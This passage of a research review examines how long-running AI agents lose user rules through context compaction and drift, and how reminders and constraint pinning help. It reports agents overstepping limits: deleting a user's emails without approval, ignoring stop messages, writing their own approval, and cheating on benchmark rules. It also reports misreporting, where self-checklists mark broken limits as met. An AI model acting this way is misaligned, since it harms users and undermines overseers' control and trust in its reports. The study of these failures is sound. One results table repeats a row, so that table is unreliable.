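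Gamage favors dilution of the policy file as the explanation, but the alternative is self-reinforcement. Every reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the agent an example to copy in the next one, while a reply without bullet points leaves no such visible pattern. Once an agent has used bullet points, its own history also contains examples of breaking the rule.

Gamage objects that self-reinforcement should have kept compliance with the requirements uniformly high from turn 5, which did not happen in Nemotron. But examples take time to accumulate, so self-reinforcement would produce a rise like Nemotron's, which included the incident number in 37 percent of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25.

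The results with the extra tools are also inconclusive. The tools added thousands of tokens to the context but barely changed Mistral's use of bullet points from turn 10 on. In Qwen, they cut compliance at turn 5 from 60 to 10 percent. In the two models that also received the unrelated definitions, length alone accounted for 38 percent of the tools' effect in one and none in the other. Yet across models, total tokens predicted failures better than the number of turns did. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations, and suggests testing agents late in a conversation with an artificially clean history.

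The abstract states that inserting the rules again restores compliance, but the paper reports no test of this. It only proposes repeating them at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. Those intervals are based on the point at which the agent already breaks the bullet-point rule in half of its reports. If dilution is the cause, a fresh copy of the rule should be enough. If the agent is copying its own earlier reports, the reminder has to compete with every violation still in the context, so it would work best before the first violation.

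### Restating everything after a bad start

Laban and colleagues measured how well restating all the instructions helps a model after earlier turns have gone wrong. In tasks such as writing a function or solving a math problem, a simulated user revealed the instructions one piece per turn. Models often answered too early, then relied too much on their own wrong answers. In a version called Snowball, each message repeated everything the user had said before. In another, called Recap, the user repeated all the instructions once, in a final message.

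| How the model got the instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in a single opening message | 90.9 | 84.4 |

(Average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.)

Recap's final message contains the same information as the single opening message, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with Recap and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The main difference is that Recap's message comes after a conversation that includes the models' own failed attempts. Even with a full and accurate restatement, the models recovered only about half of the points they had lost.

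Recap also can't be used in practice, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. Snowball avoids that problem but helped less. The tests were chats in which 2024 models received their instructions in pieces, so the figures don't apply directly to an agent that had its whole goal from the start.

### Reminders in coding agents

Liu and colleagues tested scheduled reminders in SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported software bugs. Its standard plan tells the agent to explore the code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models on 497 bug reports. Identical runs can differ considerably, so the researchers also looked only at bugs that had the same outcome in three runs of the standard plan without reminders, and the reminders still helped.

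Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely with reminders. The other three models followed it about as closely as before but still fixed more bugs. Liu and colleagues observed that reminders kept agents from starting side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. The reminders may therefore have kept the agents working on the repair without making them follow each step of the plan.

Agents also ignore many reminders. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) inserted a reminder when a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, made one of four kinds of error, such as ignoring a tool's feedback or editing code without evidence that it was relevant. The model then corrected or avoided the error 45.8 percent of the time. After training on successful coding runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders, it did so 77.1 percent of the time.

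These rates can replace r in the spacing formula. Suppose an agent returns all the way to its goal when it follows a reminder and doesn't move toward it when it ignores one. If it follows a share p of its reminders, the average r² is 1 − p, and the variance just before a reminder is kσ²/p. With k = 10, this is about 22σ² at the lower rate and 13σ² at the higher one. Correcting one error doesn't return the agent fully to its goal, so the real improvement would be smaller.

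With all four kinds of reminder switched on, the untrained model's average success rate on three sets of coding tasks rose modestly, from 36.6 to 39.2 percent. Reminders that applied only to the next decision generally helped more than one that stayed in view throughout, and using both worked best. The two types carried different information, so timing alone may not explain the advantage.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model to act as if it had been reminded. On failed runs, the student model learned to match the predictions of a teacher, which was a copy of the model that could see reminders the student could not. Together with training on the student's own successful runs, this raised the success rate from 41.6 to 47.9 percent, with no reminders in use. Training can apparently provide some of the benefit of reminders without taking up context.

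Wu and colleagues saw larger gains from their second model. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent on command-line tasks and from 55.0 to 61.8 percent on customer-service tasks. But Opus is the stronger model, so Sonnet may have benefited from Opus's judgment as well as from being reminded. When Opus 4.6 both wrote the reminders and did the tasks, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points. The reminders also covered failed commands and facts about the environment, so none of these figures measures the effect of restating the goal alone.

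### When the agent does the restating

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested having models write their own restatements of the goal. Seven models drafted research proposals from briefs with fixed limits, such as a maximum budget, while the user kept asking for more novelty and components. In one version, the models also had to reflect on the original brief after turns 2 and 4.

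This helped some models and hardly affected others. The measure was the share of final proposals that stretched or broke at least one limit even though the model could restate the limits correctly. That share fell from 55 to 36 percent for Qwen3-235B and from 99 to 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among Sonnet's proposals that a length cap hadn't cut short, it fell from 100 to 55 percent. Llama 3.3 70B stayed above 90 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25 percent. The absolute percentages depend on which model judged the proposals, and most of these cases were stretched limits, not clear violations.

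The reflection may have come too late. Without it, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that departed from the brief rose from 42 percent at turn 1 to 79 percent at turn 2, but only to 87 percent by turn 5. Most of the departures from the brief were therefore already in the draft when the first reflection would have taken place.

Kruthof's prompts also asked for a checklist of the limits at the end. In the runs of five commercial models, a judge found 282 cases in which the final proposal stretched or broke a limit. The model's checklist included that limit in 229 of them, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged a problem. This is a bad sign for an agent that relies on its own task list. The list can state every rule correctly but wrongly mark some as met, so that at each later step the agent sees nothing to fix.

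### Whether reminders wear off

None of these experiments measured displacement at each step between reminders, so they can't show how long a reminder's effect lasts. The closest data come from chats and are mixed. Divergence sometimes rose again after the reminders in Dongre and colleagues' study, while the repeated system prompts in Li and colleagues' study still worked well in later turns.

OpenDev's developers report that the model learns to ignore a reminder that appears on every step. Some of their reminders also sent the agent into a loop of responding to the reminder itself. They now limit reminders about unfinished tasks to two and those about errors to three, after which the harness accepts the agent's decision. The developers give no measurements, but Wu and colleagues found that selective reminders worked better than reminding the agent every time. But Liu and colleagues found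 that reminders every five steps helped, so regular repetition isn't always harmful.

No experiment compared the effect of a reminder's tenth appearance with its first. If repetition raised r from 0.5 to 0.9, the peak variance in the spacing formula would roughly quadruple.

### When the restatement is wrong

A harness that copies the user's own words keeps the stated goal fixed. An agent that rewrites the goal from its own last version of it may shift it a little each time. If each rewrite moves the goal by a random amount with variance τ², its variance after n rewrites is nτ². Suppose τ is half the noise of one step and the agent rewrites the goal every 10 steps. After 1,000 steps, the typical shift is five times the noise of one step. Rewriting from the user's original message each time would limit the shift to the error of a single rewrite.

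A restatement can also accurately repeat a plan that is out of date. Thariq (2026), in *Lessons from Building Claude Code*, describes how Anthropic's coding agent kept a to-do list and got a reminder of it every five turns. The reminders kept earlier models on track, but they led Claude Opus 4.5 to treat the list as fixed. The agent stuck to the plan from the start of the run when it should have changed it based on what it had since learned.

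Liu and colleagues found that a plan missing the step of reproducing the bug or checking the fix could hurt agents' performance more than having no plan. Some of that harm came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which began to produce malformed tool calls. Liu and colleagues didn't test reminders of the incomplete plans, but repeating a bad plan every five steps would probably increase the harm.

Anthropic has since moved away from written lists. According to its documentation on *todo tracking*, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a list, and the list tools are on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Repeating prohibitions may also be counterproductive. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted after a July 2026 talk with the Claude Code team that lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the latest models' work. Both are reports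 from practice, without published figures, and neither shows how well the newer models keep to a user's original restrictions over a long run.

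## What compaction keeps and what it drops

Compaction replaces the agent's history with a summary, usually written by the agent's own model, whereas a reminder restates the goal and leaves the history in place. Unless the harness also keeps the user's original message, the summary becomes the agent's only record of what the user asked for, and the agent works toward whatever goal the summary states.

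### One compaction, step by step

Compaction starts when the context reaches a set size. Agent software from Docker starts compacting at 90 percent of the context window. So does Inspect, a framework for testing models, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who build on its models, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, which is 15 percent of a million-token window.

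The harness then sends the model the whole context with a prompt to summarize it. In the default prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as its current state, the next steps and what it has learned. The prompt doesn't mention rules or restrictions. Developers can replace it with their own, and in one example prompt, Anthropic asks for the user's original request, word for word, and any corrections the user made.

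Next, the harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and anything it keeps word for word, and the agent continues from there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that 100,000-token histories shrank by a factor of 182 on average, to roughly 550 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were about as long, so the summary of a longer history has less room for each detail.

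When the agent's new work fills the context again, the model writes a second summary from the first one and the work done since. It no longer has the user's original messages, so if the first summary left out a rule, the second can include it only if the rule appeared somewhere else, such as in a file the agent read.

### Shortening without a summary

A harness can also free space by deleting text according to fixed rules. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results and old reasoning. After the harness clears a test result, the agent can still see that it ran the test, but not the output. The user's messages stay, so this method can't remove a rule that the user typed, although it can remove one that the agent read in a file. The space it frees is limited, so a long enough run also needs a summary.

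Discarding the oldest turns is simpler and keeps the recent ones word for word. But users usually state the goal at the start, so it is discarded first unless the harness protects it. Wang and colleagues tested a version that kept only the five most recent turns, and a rule in the first user message survived in at most 0.4 percent of cases. They also tested LLMLingua-2, a small model that deletes individual words it classifies as unimportant, and it preserved none of the rules.

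### What current products preserve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats an instruction differently depending on where the user put it. The table follows Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

| Where the instruction is | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Stays unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md, a file of lasting instructions in the project's main folder | The harness reads it in again from disk |
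| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Disappears until the agent reads a file in that subfolder |
| Rules tied to certain files | Disappear until the agent reads a matching file |
| Skills (packaged instructions) the agent has used | The harness inserts them again, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total |
| Messages the user typed | The model summarizes them |

The summary covers the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, important code, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. According to Anthropic, the harness also reads in up to five recently modified files after compaction, if each is no longer than 5,000 tokens. The agent fixing the payment bug therefore gets the payment code back exactly as it was, but the user's instruction to stay inside one folder is kept only if the summary includes it.

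Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers who use the company's models in their own software can choose to summarize only the older turns and keep the recent ones word for word. This preserves the user's latest instructions, but the first ones are still summarized.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps one summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026). An agent with a single short assignment would therefore keep it word for word. If the user sends many messages or pastes in a lot of text, the earliest messages are dropped first.

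OpenAI's API returns the summary encrypted, so developers can't read it to check whether it still contains a given rule. The new context can also include items from the old one. Automatic compaction preserves the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation, however many times it runs.

### Task scores with more and fewer compactions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on tasks that keep an agent busy for hours. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and three benchmarks:

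- In PaperBench, the agent writes code to replicate a machine-learning paper. The test used three papers and allowed 10 hours for each.
- In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a command-line program from scratch in six hours. It can run the original and read its documentation, but it doesn't get the source code. The test used two programs.
- In PostTrainBench, the agent has 10 hours and one GPU to improve a small language model through further training. The test combined two such models with three target skills.

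Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. Gemini rarely used enough context to trigger compaction, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

The researchers varied the number of compactions by moving the threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest threshold, all three averaged two or fewer.

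Opus's and GPT-5.4's scores barely changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward, but its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. The number of compactions can't fully explain GPT-5.3-Codex's drop on PaperBench, because GPT-5.4's scores stayed steady even in runs with 16 or more. GPT-5.4 may write better summaries or be better at resuming work from them.

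Salle and colleagues then compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold.

| Strategy | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| The agent's model summarizes its own history | The baseline |
| The harness also clears old tool results | Close to the baseline for every model |
| The harness also saves the full history to a file | Close to the baseline for Opus and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 |
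| The harness deletes older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; the others did not fall |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | Opus stayed near the baseline; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18 and GPT-5.4 from 0.59 to 0.43 |

No strategy clearly beat the plain summary on any benchmark. Saving the full history to a file didn't help, even though nothing was permanently lost. An agent has to open the file to benefit from it, and may not know that anything is missing.

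Each PaperBench score is based on about six runs (two on each of three papers), so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission, and such runs were common on the other two benchmarks.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the kind of task, in which the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is in files it can reread. In an earlier result they cite, a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on one whose answers depend on almost every line of the input.

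### Rules that disappear from the summaries

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not submit the original program's source code or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first user message, so they survive a compaction only if the summary includes them. OpenCode's summary prompt includes an instruction to record constraints that should persist.

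Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check each summary for each of the three rules. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. A human who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with Sonnet. When they disagreed, Sonnet had usually counted a rule as kept when the human had not, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The models differed enormously:

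| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |

(Averages over all compactions in the ProgramBench runs, including runs on a third program.)

GPT-5.4's task scores held steady even though its summaries lost more than half of the rules, so a stable score doesn't show that the summary kept the rules. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue the task. That would explain the loss, because an agent can continue without a rule even if it needs the rule to do the task correctly.

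### Why the losses slow down

In the experiment, 36 percent of the rules were left after ten compactions. The first summary kept 2.08 of 3 rules, or 69 percent. If every later compaction had kept the same share of the remaining rules, less than 3 percent (0.69¹⁰) would have been left after ten.

| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share left | Share left at the first compaction's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
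| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 2.6% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | under 0.01% |

Between the first compaction and the tenth, only about 7 percent of the remaining rules disappeared per compaction. One likely reason is that a rule is easier to find once it is in a summary. At the first compaction, the model has to pick the rule out of 160,000 tokens or more. After that, the rule is in a short text at the start of the context, often in a list of instructions that the model can copy.

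Differences between runs also slow the average loss. Suppose half the runs never lose a rule and the other half lose 61 percent of their remaining rules at every compaction. The average loss at the first compaction is then 31 percent, but half of all the rules remain after ten compactions. The loss rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by about this much. An agent can also recover a lost rule, for example by rereading its own notes if it wrote the rule there. The average number of rules lost would be the same even if the three rules tended to survive or disappear together.

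The rise from 0.92 to 2.65 probably exaggerates how much a single run loses over time. The GPT models compacted far more often than Opus, so the averages for late compactions come mostly from the models that drop the most rules. Few runs reached a thirtieth compaction.

### Instructions in real coding sessions

Users often give an agent new instructions while it works, which the benchmarks don't capture. Salle and colleagues therefore examined 44 recorded sessions of people working with Claude Code. They extracted 269 instructions that still applied when a compaction happened, and the next summary conveyed 81 percent of them.

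The summaries dropped some kinds of instructions more often than others. They dropped 6.2 percent of feature requests, such as adding a button, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. With a stricter second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall loss was 24.5 percent, but feature requests were still dropped least often.

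A feature request usually leaves a trace in the code, and the agent needs the request to know what to build next. But when the agent obeys an instruction not to edit a file, the file doesn't change, so the next model to read the project can't tell that editing it was forbidden.

### Whether agents then break the lost rules

Salle and colleagues state that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain when an agent starts to cheat. Their counts support this for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the GPT models. In 10 of the 12 runs where Opus broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, typically within roughly the first 30 of about 1,400 steps. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of its 11 such runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. In 15 of those 21 GPT runs, the first violation came after a summary had dropped the rule that was broken.

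This timing proves little, because the GPT models' summaries drop most rules anyway. A better test is whether agents break dropped rules more often than rules the summary kept. The researchers took the runs that had no violations before the first compaction and tracked each rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and preserved rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29 percent) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19 percent). Both differences suggest that dropping rules does harm, but either could easily be due to chance.

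Cheating may also lead an agent to leave rules out of its summary. An agent that is already downloading the original source code has little reason to write that it must not use the internet.

When the researchers gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, runs with more compactions scored worse. The average was 0.03 below the task mean with no compactions and 0.28 below it with 32 or more, while scores without this penalty stayed within 0.07 of the mean. But runs with more compactions are usually longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule, so the trend doesn't show that compaction caused the lower scores.

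### An inbox and a rule against deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. It began deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction in the process (quoted in Willison, 2026).

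No logs of the run are public, so outsiders can't check Yue's explanation. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why, in the screenshot Yue posted, the agent kept running commands after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar request. Their agent, which ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an inbox of 460 emails and a tool that deleted emails without asking for confirmation. The user told it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but added, "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with the same summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going." The researchers made 20 such compactions and continued each with five different messages, for 100 sessions in total.

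The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, yet only 5 of the 20 summaries, covering 25 sessions, kept the approval rule. The agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8 percent). This is much stronger evidence of harm than the ProgramBench results, although it depends on just 20 summaries from a single model.

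Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step. So the missing rule is only part of the problem. At least one summary had also recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which makes "Keep going" sound like permission to delete.

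The comparison with the period before compaction isn't quite even, because the agent was at an earlier stage of the job. A cleaner comparison would be with runs that continue past the same point without compaction.

### How many rules survive in controlled tests

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 lasting instructions, such as using metric units or showing a draft before sending any message. They inserted these one at a time into the first user message of long histories from a tool-using agent, a research agent and ordinary chats. They then compacted the histories in eight ways and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the instruction was still there.

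| What shortened the history | Tool-using agent | Research agent | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the five most recent turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
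| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

(Percentage of instructions that survived one compaction. GPT-5.4-mini summarized histories of 220,000 tokens, the others 100,000.)

The share of constraints kept averaged 17 percent and ranged from 0 to 98 percent. The highest result came from a prompt with a dedicated section for constraints, but the same model and prompt kept only 6.7 percent in chats. Each long chat consisted of about 128 shorter ones joined together, so a rule from the first could easily look irrelevant by the end.

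Rules at the start of the history were the least likely to survive compaction. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36 percent of rules in the first user message of the tool-using agent's history survived, compared with 57 percent of those in the middle and 80 percent of those in the last message. Users of long-running agents normally give their instructions in the first message. Labeling a rule as important helped, as did repeating it, but repetitions beyond about 30 added little. Asking the summarizer to preserve every lasting rule raised the share that survived in chats from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B.

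Wang and colleagues also tested behavior, using six of the rules and a model that could call tools. The model acted in line with the rule 28 percent of the time when nobody had stated it, and 73 percent of the time when the rule was at the start of the full history. After compaction, this fell to 32 percent, so the rule had almost no effect. When the researchers added the rule after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7 percent. The rule worked better next to a short summary than at the start of a long history, which is consistent with instruction dilution, though it was also closer to the model's next action.

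To preserve these rules, the researchers added a separate extractor, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The harness attaches this list to the summary. With the extractor, between 90 and 95 percent of the rules survived, and compliance rose to between 93 and 96 percent. Extraction is easier than summarizing because the model looks for one thing in a short text instead of deciding what to keep from a whole history. But the extractor only adds to its list, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay there.

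### Why 17 and 81 percent can both be right

The 17 percent average from Wang and colleagues and the 81 percent from Salle and colleagues' coding sessions measure different things. The 17 percent average includes several small models and two methods that don't write summaries, while GPT-5.4-mini alone averaged 50 percent. The coding sessions used Claude Code, whose models are much stronger than most of the ones Wang and colleagues tested.

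The instructions also differed. More than a third of those in the coding sessions were feature requests, which compaction nearly always keeps. Without feature requests, retention drops from 81 to 74 percent, and for exclusions and working instructions it is about 64 percent. Wang and colleagues left out instructions that were part of the task and inserted most of their rules into unrelated conversations. Their judge also required the summary to state the rule as an instruction, while the judge for the coding sessions accepted a clear implication.

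To check whether inserting rules made the losses look worse, Wang and colleagues also collected 126 restrictions from real bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. So the model that writes the summary probably accounts for much of the gap. The figures from real sessions are the better guide for a current coding agent. By those figures, a single compaction still drops about one in three restrictions.

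### The same task without its limits

The simple model of return treats displacement as a single number. An agent with a task and a rule needs two, one for its distance from the task and one for how far it has gone beyond the rule. If a summary keeps the task but drops the rule, the agent still returns after an error, but to the task without the rule. For example, an agent told to fix a bug while working in only one folder would go back to fixing the bug without the limit to that folder.

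How much harm a dropped rule does probably depends on whether the task gives the agent a reason to break it. An agent can rebuild a program without going online, which may be why so few agents broke the missing ProgramBench rules. In the inbox case, deleting emails was the obvious next step, and only the user's rule gave the agent a reason not to. In a case like that, an agent that returns more reliably to its summarized task will break the missing rule sooner.

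## Keeping instructions outside the summary

The surest way to preserve a rule through compaction is to keep it out of the text the model summarizes. The harness stores the goal and the rules separately and copies them word for word into the new context after each compaction. The agent fixing the payment bug would then still see the user's exact instruction to work in only one folder, even after thirty compactions.

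### A fixed text to return to

When each summary builds on the one before, errors in the stated goal add up, just as they do when an agent keeps rewriting its own goal. Instructions kept outside the summary stay the same through any number of compactions, so an agent that takes its goal from them still works from the original goal after each one.

Compaction also makes the protected text a larger part of what the model reads. If the model attended equally to every token, 2,000 tokens of instructions would get 1.25 percent of its attention in a full context of 160,000 tokens, and 40 percent next to a 3,000-token summary. Each compaction therefore acts like a strong reminder, though the share falls again as the context refills.

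However, only the instructions return to their original wording. The summary still describes the agent's current plan, and the agent's changes to files remain. If the agent has spent an hour editing files outside the permitted folder, the summary may list another such edit as the next step, even though the instructions forbid it.

### The same request before and after compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how much an agent's compliance with a rule depends on whether the rule is still in its context. Each scenario began with a rule, continued with harmless work that filled the conversation, and ended with a request that the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when email had to stay within the company. The agent answered with a single tool call, and a program checked whether the call broke the rule.

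Seven models did nine tasks three times in each condition. When the rule was visible, none broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of episodes. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 percent of episodes.

A judge model then checked whether the rule was still in the compacted context. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it remained and in 38 percent of the 315 where it did not. These counts include some runs in which Chen deliberately interfered with compaction. A simpler keyword check, which covered all seven models, gave rates of 1 and 43 percent. By that check, agents that lost the rule in compaction broke it about as often as agents that never had it, whose rate was 47 percent.

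Episodes that kept the rule may have differed in other ways from those that lost it, so Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1 to isolate the rule's effect. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. The model also never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the cause.

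### Who writes the summary and how short it is

Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries, using the five tasks with company-specific rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

(Percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule, from 15 episodes per cell.)

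Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer, not the agent. The summarizer's effect is well supported, since GLM's summaries kept violations low for every agent. But when DeepSeek wrote the summary, violation rates ranged from 33 to 93 percent across agents, so the agent also matters when the rule is missing from the summary.

GLM's good record also depended on the summarizing software. With LangMem, a library that manages agents' memory, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

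As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. After four rounds of compaction, violations reached 78 percent.

Chen kept the summaries short on purpose, which may exaggerate the problem, but the compression was not always extreme. Cutting 5,900 tokens to 300 words is about a 15-fold reduction, whereas Wang and colleagues compacted long histories by a factor of 182.

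*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rules disappear because a model rewrites the history, not because the history gets shorter. It cites a test in which agents solved as many software bugs with placeholders in place of old tool results as they did with summaries. But the test didn't measure whether rules survived, and according to Salle and colleagues, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

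Chen's comparison of compaction methods also contradicts this explanation. Deleting the oldest turns produced the most violations, at 38 percent, even though it rewrites nothing. A method that kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, produced none.

### Company rules and norms from training

Five of Chen's tasks used rules that a company might choose for itself. The other four involved actions that models often refuse even without an instruction, because developers train them to.

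| Forbidden action | Rise in violations after compaction, in points |
|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | 43 |
| Working outside the approved cloud region | 33 |
| Deleting production data | 14 |
| Reading a private login key | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's Social Security number | 0 |
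| Turning off audit logging | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the company rules and 6 for the others. Compaction doesn't affect a norm from training, because the norm is stored in the model's weights, but a $100 spending limit exists only in the context, so a summary can drop it. Safety tests that include only requests for widely condemned actions would therefore miss most of the loss.

Norms from training can't replace written rules, because an operator can't choose them for each job. They can also conflict with the assigned goal. Saebo and colleagues, for example, found that coding agents abandoned rules that went against privacy or security.

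### Putting the rule back unchanged

Whether a rule survived compaction depended on where the harness kept it. In tests with three models and the five company rules, violations rose by 50 points after compaction when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness left that message out of compaction, not because system messages have any special authority.

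Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, extends the same protection to rules from other places. The harness copies each rule into a protected store, reinserts it after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. This used about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero for all seven models. In a larger run with five models and 270 episodes per condition, the violation rate was again zero (95 percent confidence interval up to 1.4 percent). Pinning also worked with every compaction method tested, and when the relevant rule was among 15 others.

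The agents didn't achieve this by refusing everything. Chen gave three of the models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit. The models completed 99 percent of these with the rule pinned and 90 percent with the rule in the full history.

Chen acknowledges that pinning needs a rule the harness can quote, so it can't protect a limit the user only implied. It can also fail when later text appears to come from the operator and cancels the rule. The agent receives both the rule and the cancellation as text, so it can't reliably tell whether the change is genuine. Chen suggests sending real changes through a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate.

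Rules were also easier to find in this test than in ordinary use, because each scenario stated its rule in a separate turn. Real users mention rules in passing, and Wang and colleagues' extractor missed 5 to 10 percent of them.

### Protected text in recorded agent runs

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested rule placement on real histories, at 1,672 points in customer-service runs and 324 points in five bug-fixing runs. At each point, the rule was either in protected text or in an early ordinary message. The study varied the ratio of other text to the space available for it from 0.5 to 3 and checked what the harness would pass to the model.

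The protected rule survived at every ratio. When the rule was in an ordinary message, the result depended on the context manager. One manager dropped the message once the ratio reached 0.75. Another, which keeps the beginning and end of the history, preserved it in 43 percent of cases at a ratio of 0.5 and in none at 3. A third, which summarizes the history, weakened the rule once the history was long enough to trigger a summary. The original runs had used at most 11 percent of the available space, so this stress test doesn't show how often agents lose rules in practice.

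Protected text can also become too long for the space available. In a test with 48 cases and limited room, a harness that inserted the applicable rules as best it could continued with an incomplete set in 25 cases, without any warning. When the harness first checked that the whole set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. Claude Code can also lose instructions, because it keeps only the beginning of a long skill when it reinserts it. Anthropic therefore advises putting the most important instructions first.

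### How many violations protection prevents

Let s be the share of compactions that keep a rule, d the rate at which agents break the rule when it is missing, and k the rate when it is present. The overall rate is then

(1 − s)·d + s·k

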